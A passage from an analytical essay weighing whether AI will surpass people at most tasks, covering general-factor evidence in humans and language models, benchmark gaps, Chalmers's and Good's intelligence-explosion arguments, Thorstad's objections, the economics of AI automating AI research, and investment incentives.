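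Kelly wrote that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. The claim about performance has held up poorly, since METR's time horizon has doubled about 14 times since then. He could answer that the length of the software tasks an AI can complete doesn't measure its smartness, which is consistent with the rest of his view.

### The general factor in people

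Psychologists have argued about how separate mental abilities are since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general factor, now called *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between people's scores on different tests as 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variation in scores as 40% to 50%.

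These two figures are nearly the same fact. Take $k$ tests and suppose that every pair has the same correlation $r$. The weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variation in scores, which statisticians call the first principal component, then accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

With ten tests that all correlate at $r = 0.45$, the general factor's share of the variance is about 50%. Finding a large general factor is thus mostly the same as finding that the correlations are high, and it doesn't explain why they are.

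In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Shalizi (2007) points out that algebra guarantees a general factor whenever all the correlations among tests are positive. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average.

His more striking demonstration follows an idea that Godfrey Thomson published in the 1910s. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 abilities each, all independent of one another. He then made up 11 tests, each of which added together hundreds of these abilities. Some abilities counted towards several tests and others towards only one. Factor analysis found a single factor behind 48% of the variation, which was higher than the average of 29% over a thousand repetitions, and the data passed a standard test for having only one factor. Nothing in the simulation corresponded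 to general intelligence, and the tests correlated only because they shared some of the same abilities.

Defenders of *g* have other evidence. *g* predicts performance at school and work, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Shalizi replies that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the agreement is partly built in. He doesn't claim to have shown that *g* is unreal, since something can be real even if the evidence offered for it is bad. Dalliard, a critic of Shalizi quoted in the LessWrong post *g a statistical myth*, answers that a scale for ranking people can exist whatever goes on in their brains.

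A forecaster of AI doesn't have to decide whether Spearman or Thomson was right. If Spearman was right, raising the general factor improves performance on every task, while on Thomson's account a system that acquires one ingredient gets better at every task that uses it. Either way, progress would spread from task to task, except to tasks that share few ingredients with others.

### A general factor in AI models

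Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of intelligence tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", the ability to predict the next word. With so few models, the statistical fit was rather poor.

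Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that a model's size explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor across 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results on his five core benchmarks.

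| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% for the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reached a similar result in 2024. They could reproduce about a hundred models' scores on standard benchmarks almost completely from three components. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension, but Epoch has also found a second one in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on this second dimension because they were good at working as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics.

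The general factor therefore looks stronger in models than in people, but much of the difference arises because these models span several years of rapid progress, whereas people who take an intelligence test together are usually of similar age. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because older children have bigger feet and know more words. When Krakauer subtracted the upward trend in each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So a model that is unusually good for its date on one of these benchmarks still tends to be good for its date on the others.

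Even this correlation doesn't establish a common mechanism. It could arise because models learn from much the same text and because the companies with the most money can improve everything at once. But the cause matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist. Krakauer had to remove the shared upward trend to test whether abilities are linked. A forecaster needs to know whether abilities rise together, and the shared trend is the best evidence that they do.

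Krakauer also finds that the general factor is weakening. From March 2023 to March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models released from September 2024, when companies began training them to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. He concludes that models are becoming more specialised rather than converging on general intelligence. But he notes that the second figure comes from only four models, and one odd result among four can change a correlation completely. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly too easy by then. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks.

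A more basic limitation of all these studies is that they describe how models differ from one another, not how any model compares with a person. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. Factor analysis therefore can't include the abilities that models lack entirely, which are the ones that matter most to doubters.

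### What present systems can't do

Comparing models with people directly gives a much less uniform result. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used a standard psychological theory to divide human abilities into ten parts, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, about half marks or less for vision and working memory, and none for storing long-term memories, which an employee would need to do to remember the previous day's work.

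The total also illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores for the ten parts, which gives GPT-5 57%. Someone who thinks a mind needs every part to function might multiply them and take the tenth root, which gives 0% from the same results. Neither method is wrong, but both give 100% to a system that earns full marks on every part, so the choice matters less as a system's scores approach full marks.

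Some gaps between AI and human abilities close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. At that point, learning something new on the spot looked like a basic human ability that machines lacked. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All three scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

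On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing models, but the gap suggests that much of the remaining weakness lay in handling information over a long game rather than in working out the rules. The foundation doesn't think the result shows that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and playing small artificial games well is far from being able to run a research group.

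Physical skill has improved more slowly than mathematics or programming. Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are extremely complicated. Engineers also have far less data for training these skills, because the internet holds trillions of words but hardly any record of what it feels like to grip a wet plate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among the things AI still struggles with.

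They also argue that a single weakness is little evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, and still label most pictures correctly. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score shows little about a machine's other abilities, because IQ tests have only been a guide to those abilities in people.

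### Counting tasks

Comparing machines and people one task at a time answers the objection about meaning. Each task needs its own standard, but skill at chess and skill at cooking don't have to be measured on a common scale. If a machine translates better than any translator and diagnoses better than any doctor, it has passed people at both, whether or not the two skills have anything in common. Similarly, employers already choose between candidates for a job without measuring their intelligence.

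This doesn't get rid of arbitrariness altogether. "Most tasks" depends on how one divides and weighs them. If $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, machines surpass people at most tasks when

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{won}} w_i > \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} w_i,$$

where "won" is the set of tasks that machines do better. The weights could be the hours people spend on each task, the wages they earn, or one vote per occupation. The desk system that can't clean a kitchen might pass on wages and fail on hours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no weighting is uniquely correct, but the verdict is in doubt only while machines lead at around half of everything. Once they lead at 90% of tasks, the remaining tenth would need more than half the total weight to reverse it.

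Kelly's essay compares AI to the industrial revolution. He grants that machines as a class beat an individual person's physical achievements, although no one machine can beat an average person at everything. Cranes, lorries and looms took over most heavy work without anybody building a universal machine. Kelly denies that a single AI system will do everything, but he predicts that machines will beat us at many kinds of thinking. Since a set of specialist systems can count as superhuman AI, that prediction goes some way towards it.

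Even there, his argument from trade-offs makes the wrong comparison. It gives reason to think that specialised machines will outperform a general one, but the question is whether a general machine will outperform people, who are also general-purpose and have to fit all their abilities into one brain. A general system in a data centre can devote far more resources to the same abilities. Its builders can also let it pass each task to a specialist program, while the user still deals with one system.

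Language models do show trade-offs between abilities. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning ($r = 0.44$) but worse at predicting text ($r = -0.50$). Larger models, however, tended to be better at all three abilities the study measured. Trade-offs limit what builders can get from a fixed budget, but budgets have been growing.

### Most, or all

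The difference between "most" and "all" is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there are ten abilities of equal weight, and each independently has an 80% chance that machines will one day surpass people at it. The chance that they do so for at least $m$ of the ten is

$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{j=m}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.8^{j}\, 0.2^{10-j}.$$

Suppose intelligence consists of ten separate abilities, and machines have an independent 80% chance of surpassing people at each. They then have an 11% chance of surpassing people at all ten, a 68% chance for at least eight, and a 97% chance for at least six. Someone can therefore be confident that machines will surpass people at most things but not at everything.

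In reality the ten chances would not be independent, because a single breakthrough could help with several abilities, and a war or a lasting ban could stop them all. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research goes well, which gives each ability a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it goes badly, which gives each a 35% chance. Each ability's overall chance is still 80%, but any two now have a correlation of about 0.42. In the table, "fully linked" means that machines pass people either at everything or at nothing.

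| | All ten | At least eight | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 68% | 97% |
| Partly linked | 45% | 74% | 77% |
| Fully linked | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If abilities are linked, AI is much more likely to surpass humans on all tasks but somewhat less likely to surpass them on most. The more separate abilities are, as Kelly argues they are, the safer the forecast about most tasks becomes, because a failure in one ability doesn't spread to the others. A strong general factor would support a forecast of full automation of labour, but the forecast about most tasks doesn't need one.

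This result depends on the 80% figure, which is only an illustration, and a doubter may well choose a lower one. If AI has a 40% chance of surpassing people on each of ten independent abilities, its chance of surpassing them on at least six is only 17%. So if abilities are separate, AI is likely to surpass people on most of them only if it is likely to do so on each one. Support for that has to come from the arguments about what is possible and how fast AI is improving.

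Machines may also be more likely to surpass people at some abilities than at others. Suppose the chance is 90% for each of eight abilities and 20% for each of two others, perhaps dexterity and long-range judgement. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines surpass people at all ten is under 2%, and the chance for at least eight is 57%, but the chance for at least six is still 97%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict roughly this kind of mixed outcome, because they think people will probably keep some strengths as long as our minds work differently from machines. They could be right about that even if machines surpass people at most tasks.

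### When the weakest ability catches up

Grace's observation that a machine acquiring the last human skill would already be far ahead on many others can be put into numbers. Chess ratings give a convenient unit, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player who is $d$ points ahead can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points. Suppose that people could rate all ten abilities like this, that machines gain 50 points a year on each, and that they draw level with the best people on one ability every two years, beginning in year 0.

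| Year | Abilities level or ahead | Largest lead | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 900 points |
| 10 | 6 | 500 points | 400 points |
| 18 | 10 | 900 points | None |

Machines match the best people on the tenth ability in year 18. By then they lead by 100 points on the ninth, which means they score 64% against those people, and by 900 points on the one they mastered first, where they score over 99%. Their average lead across the ten abilities is 450 points.

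In year 9, machines are ahead on five abilities and behind on five, and their average lead is zero. They would count as human-level on a scale that averaged all the abilities, but their mix of strengths and weaknesses would be unlike any person's. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that AI won't pass through a generally humanlike stage. It also means that waiting for such a stage is a poor way to judge how close machines are to surpassing us.

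Real abilities would not advance in such an orderly way. Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, leave no room for a large lead. An ability could also stop improving below the human level. AI would then never reach the year 18 milestone, though it would still be ahead on six of the ten abilities soon after year 10.

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Counting tasks makes the claim meaningful but gives no reason to think that progress will spread to tasks where machines are weak. Chalmers offers a reason that assumes nothing about general intelligence and relies on two capacities instead. $G$ is a capacity, such as programming ability, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same capacity. $H$ is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

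Let $G(x)$ be the amount of $G$ that system $x$ has, and $G'(x)$ the greatest amount in any system that $x$ is able to create. Chalmers calls $G$ self-amplifying if it meets two conditions. People must be able to create systems with more of it than they have themselves. And among the systems that follow, any increase in $G$ must bring at least a proportionate increase in $G'$. If the first machine has $\delta$ times as much as people, its best successor has at least $\delta$ times as much again, and after $n$ generations

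$$G(\text{AI}_n) \ge \delta^{\,n}\, G(\text{people}).$$

With $\delta = 1.1$, a gain of 10% per generation, $G$ reaches a hundred times the human level in 49 generations.

The argument's other premise links $G$ to $H$. Chalmers requires only "loose tracking", which means that for every level $y$ of $H$ there is some level $x$ of $G$ such that every system with more than $x$ of $G$ has more than $y$ of $H$. If both premises hold, there will, absent defeaters, be systems far beyond people in both capacities. The argument does not require $G$ and $H$ to be aspects of one thing called intelligence.

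Loose tracking permits $H$ to lag a long way behind. If $H$ rises by one point each time $G$ grows tenfold, $G$ still tracks it, however long each point takes. Tracking fails if $H$ has a ceiling. Suppose that

$$H = \frac{10\,G}{G + 1},$$

with $G = 1$ for people. $H$ can then never reach 10. If people's own level of $H$ is 8, machines pass it once $G$ exceeds 4. If it is 12, no amount of programming ability will be enough. So the forecast that machines will surpass people at most tasks requires less than Chalmers's premise does. $H$ doesn't have to grow without limit, but for most tasks its ceiling has to lie above the human level.

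The evidence that gains in programming come with gains in other abilities is mixed. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the programming test in his core set still correlated positively with all four other tests, and at 0.90 with school-level arithmetic problems. Without that correction, its correlation with a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. METR found that models which can do many hours of software work still couldn't design a useful new test of AI. Robots also remain clumsy. All of this evidence comes from systems built by people, while the premise is about systems built by machines that are better than we are at building them.

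Chalmers admits that how far capacities correlate is an open question, and he expects calculation to correlate with intelligence more closely than wisdom does. But he weakens his premise so that $G$ has to track $H$ only within some type of system that builders could choose to make, not in every possible machine. It is also enough for $G$ to track the capacity to create systems that have $H$. For example, a program with no body can't wash a plate, but one that is good enough at engineering could design a robot that can.

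That reply works better for dexterity than for judgement. Anybody can see whether a plate is clean, so a designer can keep improving the robot until it succeeds. A designer who wants to build a system with better judgement than their own needs a way to recognise better judgement, and when decisions take years to prove right or wrong, the feedback is slow and ambiguous. People have built chess programs that play far better than they do, but every chess game has a clear result that designers can use to improve the program.

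## What AI that improves AI adds to the case

Good's ultraintelligent machine would differ from chess programs, which have never designed their own successors. Because it would be better at design than any person, it could build a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability as machines design better machines.

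Good's argument begins with a machine that has already surpassed people, so it can't be a reason to expect such a machine, although it can look like the main one.

Chalmers fills in the missing steps with three premises, each of which assumes that no defeater intervenes:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person (the equivalence premise).
- If there is, AI more intelligent than anyone will follow soon after (the extension premise).
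- If there is AI of that kind, AI far beyond us will follow soon after (the amplification premise).

Good's explosion is the amplification premise, but the forecast that machines will surpass people at most tasks needs only equivalence and extension. Someone who gives equivalence 80%, extension 90% if equivalence holds, and amplification 30% if both hold would put the chance that machines surpass people at 72%, and the chance of machines far beyond us at about 22%. Researchers seem to separate these two outcomes in a similar way. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) cites the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines.

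### Past the human level

Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, improving that method will produce more intelligent AI. This follows from the definition, so the open question is whether the method that reaches human level will be extendible.

Some methods of creating intelligence can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children is one, since, as Chalmers observes, getting better at reproduction wouldn't make the children smarter. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original, but Chalmers expects that altering emulated brains and experimenting on them would lead to a method that can be improved in this way. Programs and learning algorithms almost always leave room for such improvement.

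The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers says that this premise needs only a small, finite extension. The extension may not be small, since it runs from an average person's intelligence to beyond that of the most intelligent person. Chess programs could play like a club player by the late 1960s and took about thirty more years to beat the world champion. A similar delay would still be compatible with AI eventually surpassing human intelligence.

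A more serious worry is that learning from human examples could keep AI at the human level. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what people wrote, so a perfect model would write as people do, mistakes included. Chalmers's doubt that intelligence has a limit at exactly our level doesn't answer this worry, because learning from us would explain why a machine stopped there.

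This ceiling is probably real for pure imitation, though even an imitator can combine the knowledge of specialists who never met. Training can also do without human examples when a computer can score the results, as in mathematics and programming, where language models have improved most. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. When only people can judge the work, their limits may hold the machine back somewhat, but many readers who couldn't write a great novel can recognise one.

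Even if some AI abilities stopped improving at the human level, AI could still surpass people at most tasks because of its other abilities, or because it works faster or costs less.

### Gains that shrink

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design more intelligent systems. He makes the same assumption about the capacity $G$.

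Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Suppose the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Even after infinitely many generations, the total is only

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1+\frac{0.1}{2^{k}}\right)\approx 1.21$$

times the starting level. Shrinking gains don't always add up to a limit, however. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), intelligence grows without limit, but takes more than 600 generations to double.

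| Generations | Gains stay at 10% | 10% divided by generation number | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

A process that starts at the level of the most intelligent person and halves its gains ends 21% above that person. There is no explosion, but the machine has surpassed us. If the same process starts at 80% of that level, it ends at 97% and never catches up. Diminishing returns therefore threaten the forecast only if they set in well below the human level and people find no other way to improve the machines. (Nobody knows how to measure a 10% gain in intelligence, so the numbers show only the shape of the argument.)

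Chalmers doubts that returns will diminish this fast. He points out that Alan Turing's design ability seems only slightly greater than an average person's, yet that difference allowed him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Speed could also make up for shrinking gains. A machine no cleverer than the Manhattan Project's physicists, but able to do their five years of work in a second, would be far more capable than us in practice.

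A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences used a parody to show that an argument of Good's form can still fail. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, and Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains would limit the gains. AI designers, however, can increase the capacity of the systems they build. Whether that is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that machines far more intelligent than humans will follow.

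### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that there is very unlikely to be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence.

Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to centuries of accelerating growth, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. He finds Chalmers's evidence far too weak. The Turing example is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and it concerns Turing's skill at design, which many equally intelligent people lacked. He is right, and the example shouldn't persuade anyone that gains will stay proportionate for a hundred generations.

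He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who models the growth of machine intelligence as the effort going into design divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom gets an explosion that heads for infinity by assuming that the difficulty falls as machines improve, and he cites the steady doubling of computing power. But chips were getting harder to improve. Research on them became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in vastly more labour and money. Drug research also became less productive, falling from over forty new American approvals per billion dollars of spending in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s.

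Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't make good ideas easier to find, as Thorstad says. But it may supply researchers faster than the ideas get harder. Economists describe this with a model in which $A$ is the efficiency of AI methods and $R$ the research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

A positive $\beta$ means that each percentage gain is harder than the last, and a $\lambda$ below 1 means that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. If machines do all the research and their effort rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate is $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which increases with $A$ whenever the "return to research" $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. For example, if $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a tenfold improvement in methods makes each further gain about 2.5 times as hard,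 but the larger workforce does about four times as much research, so progress speeds up.

Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Thorstad notes that if machines can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms also set limits. These are good objections to predictions of growth by many orders of magnitude, but even a tenfold speed-up would matter enormously to whether AI research eventually succeeds.

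Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale, since a linear rise in rating points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Linear growth in ratings was also enough to take programs past every human player in both games.

He accepts that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Such research would be enough for the forecast to come true if AI needs only that much progress to surpass humans on most tasks. That is open to doubt, because long, messy work is hard to judge.

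### How much research AI does now

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier (GovAI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2026).

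The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A share of the work is also not a share of the progress. If Claude did its 26% in no time at all and nothing else changed, the whole would go only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74% and runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could be smaller if the 26% consists mostly of work that was holding nobody up.

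In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. GovAI reports that OpenAI claims its systems "routinely" complete such tasks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures for October, when its agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours.

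Outside tests are rarer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI, and it supports the doubter's suspicion that finding and testing a good question is a separate skill from carrying out the work.

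Better evidence would have to come mostly from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the current evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases" and as insufficient for forecasting automated research.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research a good deal without setting off an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

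$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when methods become 1% more efficient. A low value for any one of the three can bring their product below 1.

They calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is not yet enough. At 14 points a year, 9% per point would still more than triple research productivity annually, while 15% would multiply it by seven. They also see signs that the 9% is rising. But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and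 two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The GovAI paper gives a more worried assessment. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy software. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by the journalist 董, reports that the paper puts the return to research between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If machines did all the research and the returns did not fall, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

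These results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback from today's partial automation, while the five-week figure depends mostly on assuming complete automation. The past returns may also be a poor guide, because methods improved while researchers were getting far more chips for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million new AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, so they might speed up progress less than the past returns suggest.

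According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the GovAI paper, signed in a personal capacity, acknowledges that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, which has more reason than most to talk up its progress, writes in *When AI builds itself* that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not inevitable". Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computation to a problem increases repetition and waste.

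*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback from AI improving AI with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effects die away. In the paper's model, progress can be fast below this threshold if it has other causes, such as more chips, and AI can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether AI has crossed it.

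Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help to improve AI methods from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI could become extremely good at optimisation that a computer can score while improving much more slowly at nursing or negotiation, for which good data are scarce. The researchers also expect "growth spurts". If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and then the spurt ends until somebody improves the other part.

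### Faster, or more likely

Doubters reply that automated research would only make progress faster, and for much of the doubt, that is correct. If people would eventually succeed without AI's help, AI brings the date forward but doesn't change the probability of ever succeeding. If some task is impossible for machines, more researchers won't make it possible. And if good judgement takes decades to verify, extra researchers can't shorten that time.

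Faster progress improves the odds when the remaining work would take so long that something might end it first. The earlier growth model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that methods now become 2.8 times more efficient each year, as Epoch estimates, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$ as before, and that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something ends AI research for good. The table shows how long a given improvement in methods would take and the chance of achieving it before research ends.

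| Improvement needed | Fixed human workforce | Fully automated research |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 36 years, 96% | 4 years, over 99% |
| A millionfold | About 600 years, 55% | 5 years, over 99% |

Automation hardly changes the odds if a thousandfold improvement is enough, but it raises them from roughly even to near certainty if a millionfold improvement is needed. The 600-year figure is too pessimistic because the workforce and the supply of chips would also grow, while the five-year figure is too optimistic because it leaves out every bottleneck.

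Someone who doubts that machines can do research can also object that the right-hand column assumes they can already do all of AI research, including choosing the questions. If machines lack that ability, they can't use it to work out how to gain it. Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level, and partial automation leaves people more time for the parts that need judgement. But this process is slower, and people still set the pace.

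The possibility of automated research should make a doubter only slightly more confident that AI will surpass human general intelligence on most tasks. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 40% chance that it never will, made up of 20% because some obstacle may be insuperable and 20% because the work may take too long or be stopped. If research becomes automated in 60% of the cases in the second group, and this lets AI succeed in half of those, the chance of "never" falls from 40% to 34%.

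Automation could also make an interruption more likely. Suppose the five years of automated research were so dangerous, or so alarming to governments, that the yearly chance of a permanent stop rose from one in a thousand to one in ten. The chance of completing the millionfold improvement would fall to about 62%, hardly better than the slow route. The GovAI paper recommends that governments consider a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities and develop the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments.

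## Whether people will build it, and what could stop them

Even if superhuman AI is within reach, someone has to be willing to pay for it, and no one else can stop them from building it.

### What it would be worth

AI Impacts argues that the incentive to build superhuman AI will be enormous, because such AI could by definition do most human work better or more cheaply than people. It should therefore be worth at least as much as the global labour market, unless it is only slightly better than people. World output is over $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to workers, which puts the value of that market at around $50 trillion a year.

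AI Impacts concludes that somebody will probably build AI, because it expects the builders to keep a substantial part of the value, as sellers of other software do. If they couldn't keep any, they might have no reason to build it, however valuable it was. A company that kept 1% of $50 trillion would earn $500 billion a year. But AI Impacts calls the step about incentives "relatively uncertain", because social or legal penalties could cancel the profit.

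Competition could also reduce the profit. If several companies sell equally good systems, prices fall towards the cost of running them and customers get most of the benefit. Even a tenth of one per cent would be $50 billion a year, though, so companies would probably still try. A harder problem is that investors want returns long before AI reaches human level. If models stalled for ten years well short of that, the prospect of distant profits might not persuade anyone to keep paying for larger training runs.

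AI developers have continued to attract money so far. In 2023, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* put annual funding for AI at roughly $100 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about that much in annualised revenue. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These figures show that people will pay for the attempt, which is all this step of the argument requires. They don't show that the attempt will succeed, since investors have backed plenty of failures.

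Some builders have motives other than money. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gives the prospect of a much better world as one of two fundamental reasons for building the technology. Governments also have military reasons to build it.

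Some people claim that nobody can prevent it, which is a much stronger claim than AI Impacts makes. The Cosmos Institute quotes and criticises an argument that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, so machines that can entirely replace workers will come whatever anyone chooses. Large incentives are a good reason to expect people to try to build such machines, but governments sometimes stop people from doing very profitable things.

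### Disasters and decisions

Chalmers forecasts human-level AI only "absent defeaters". He reasons that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable, so defeaters can be situational or motivational. A situational defeater is a bad circumstance, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to build human-level AI, or a desire to prevent it, which a government might act on by legal, financial or military means.

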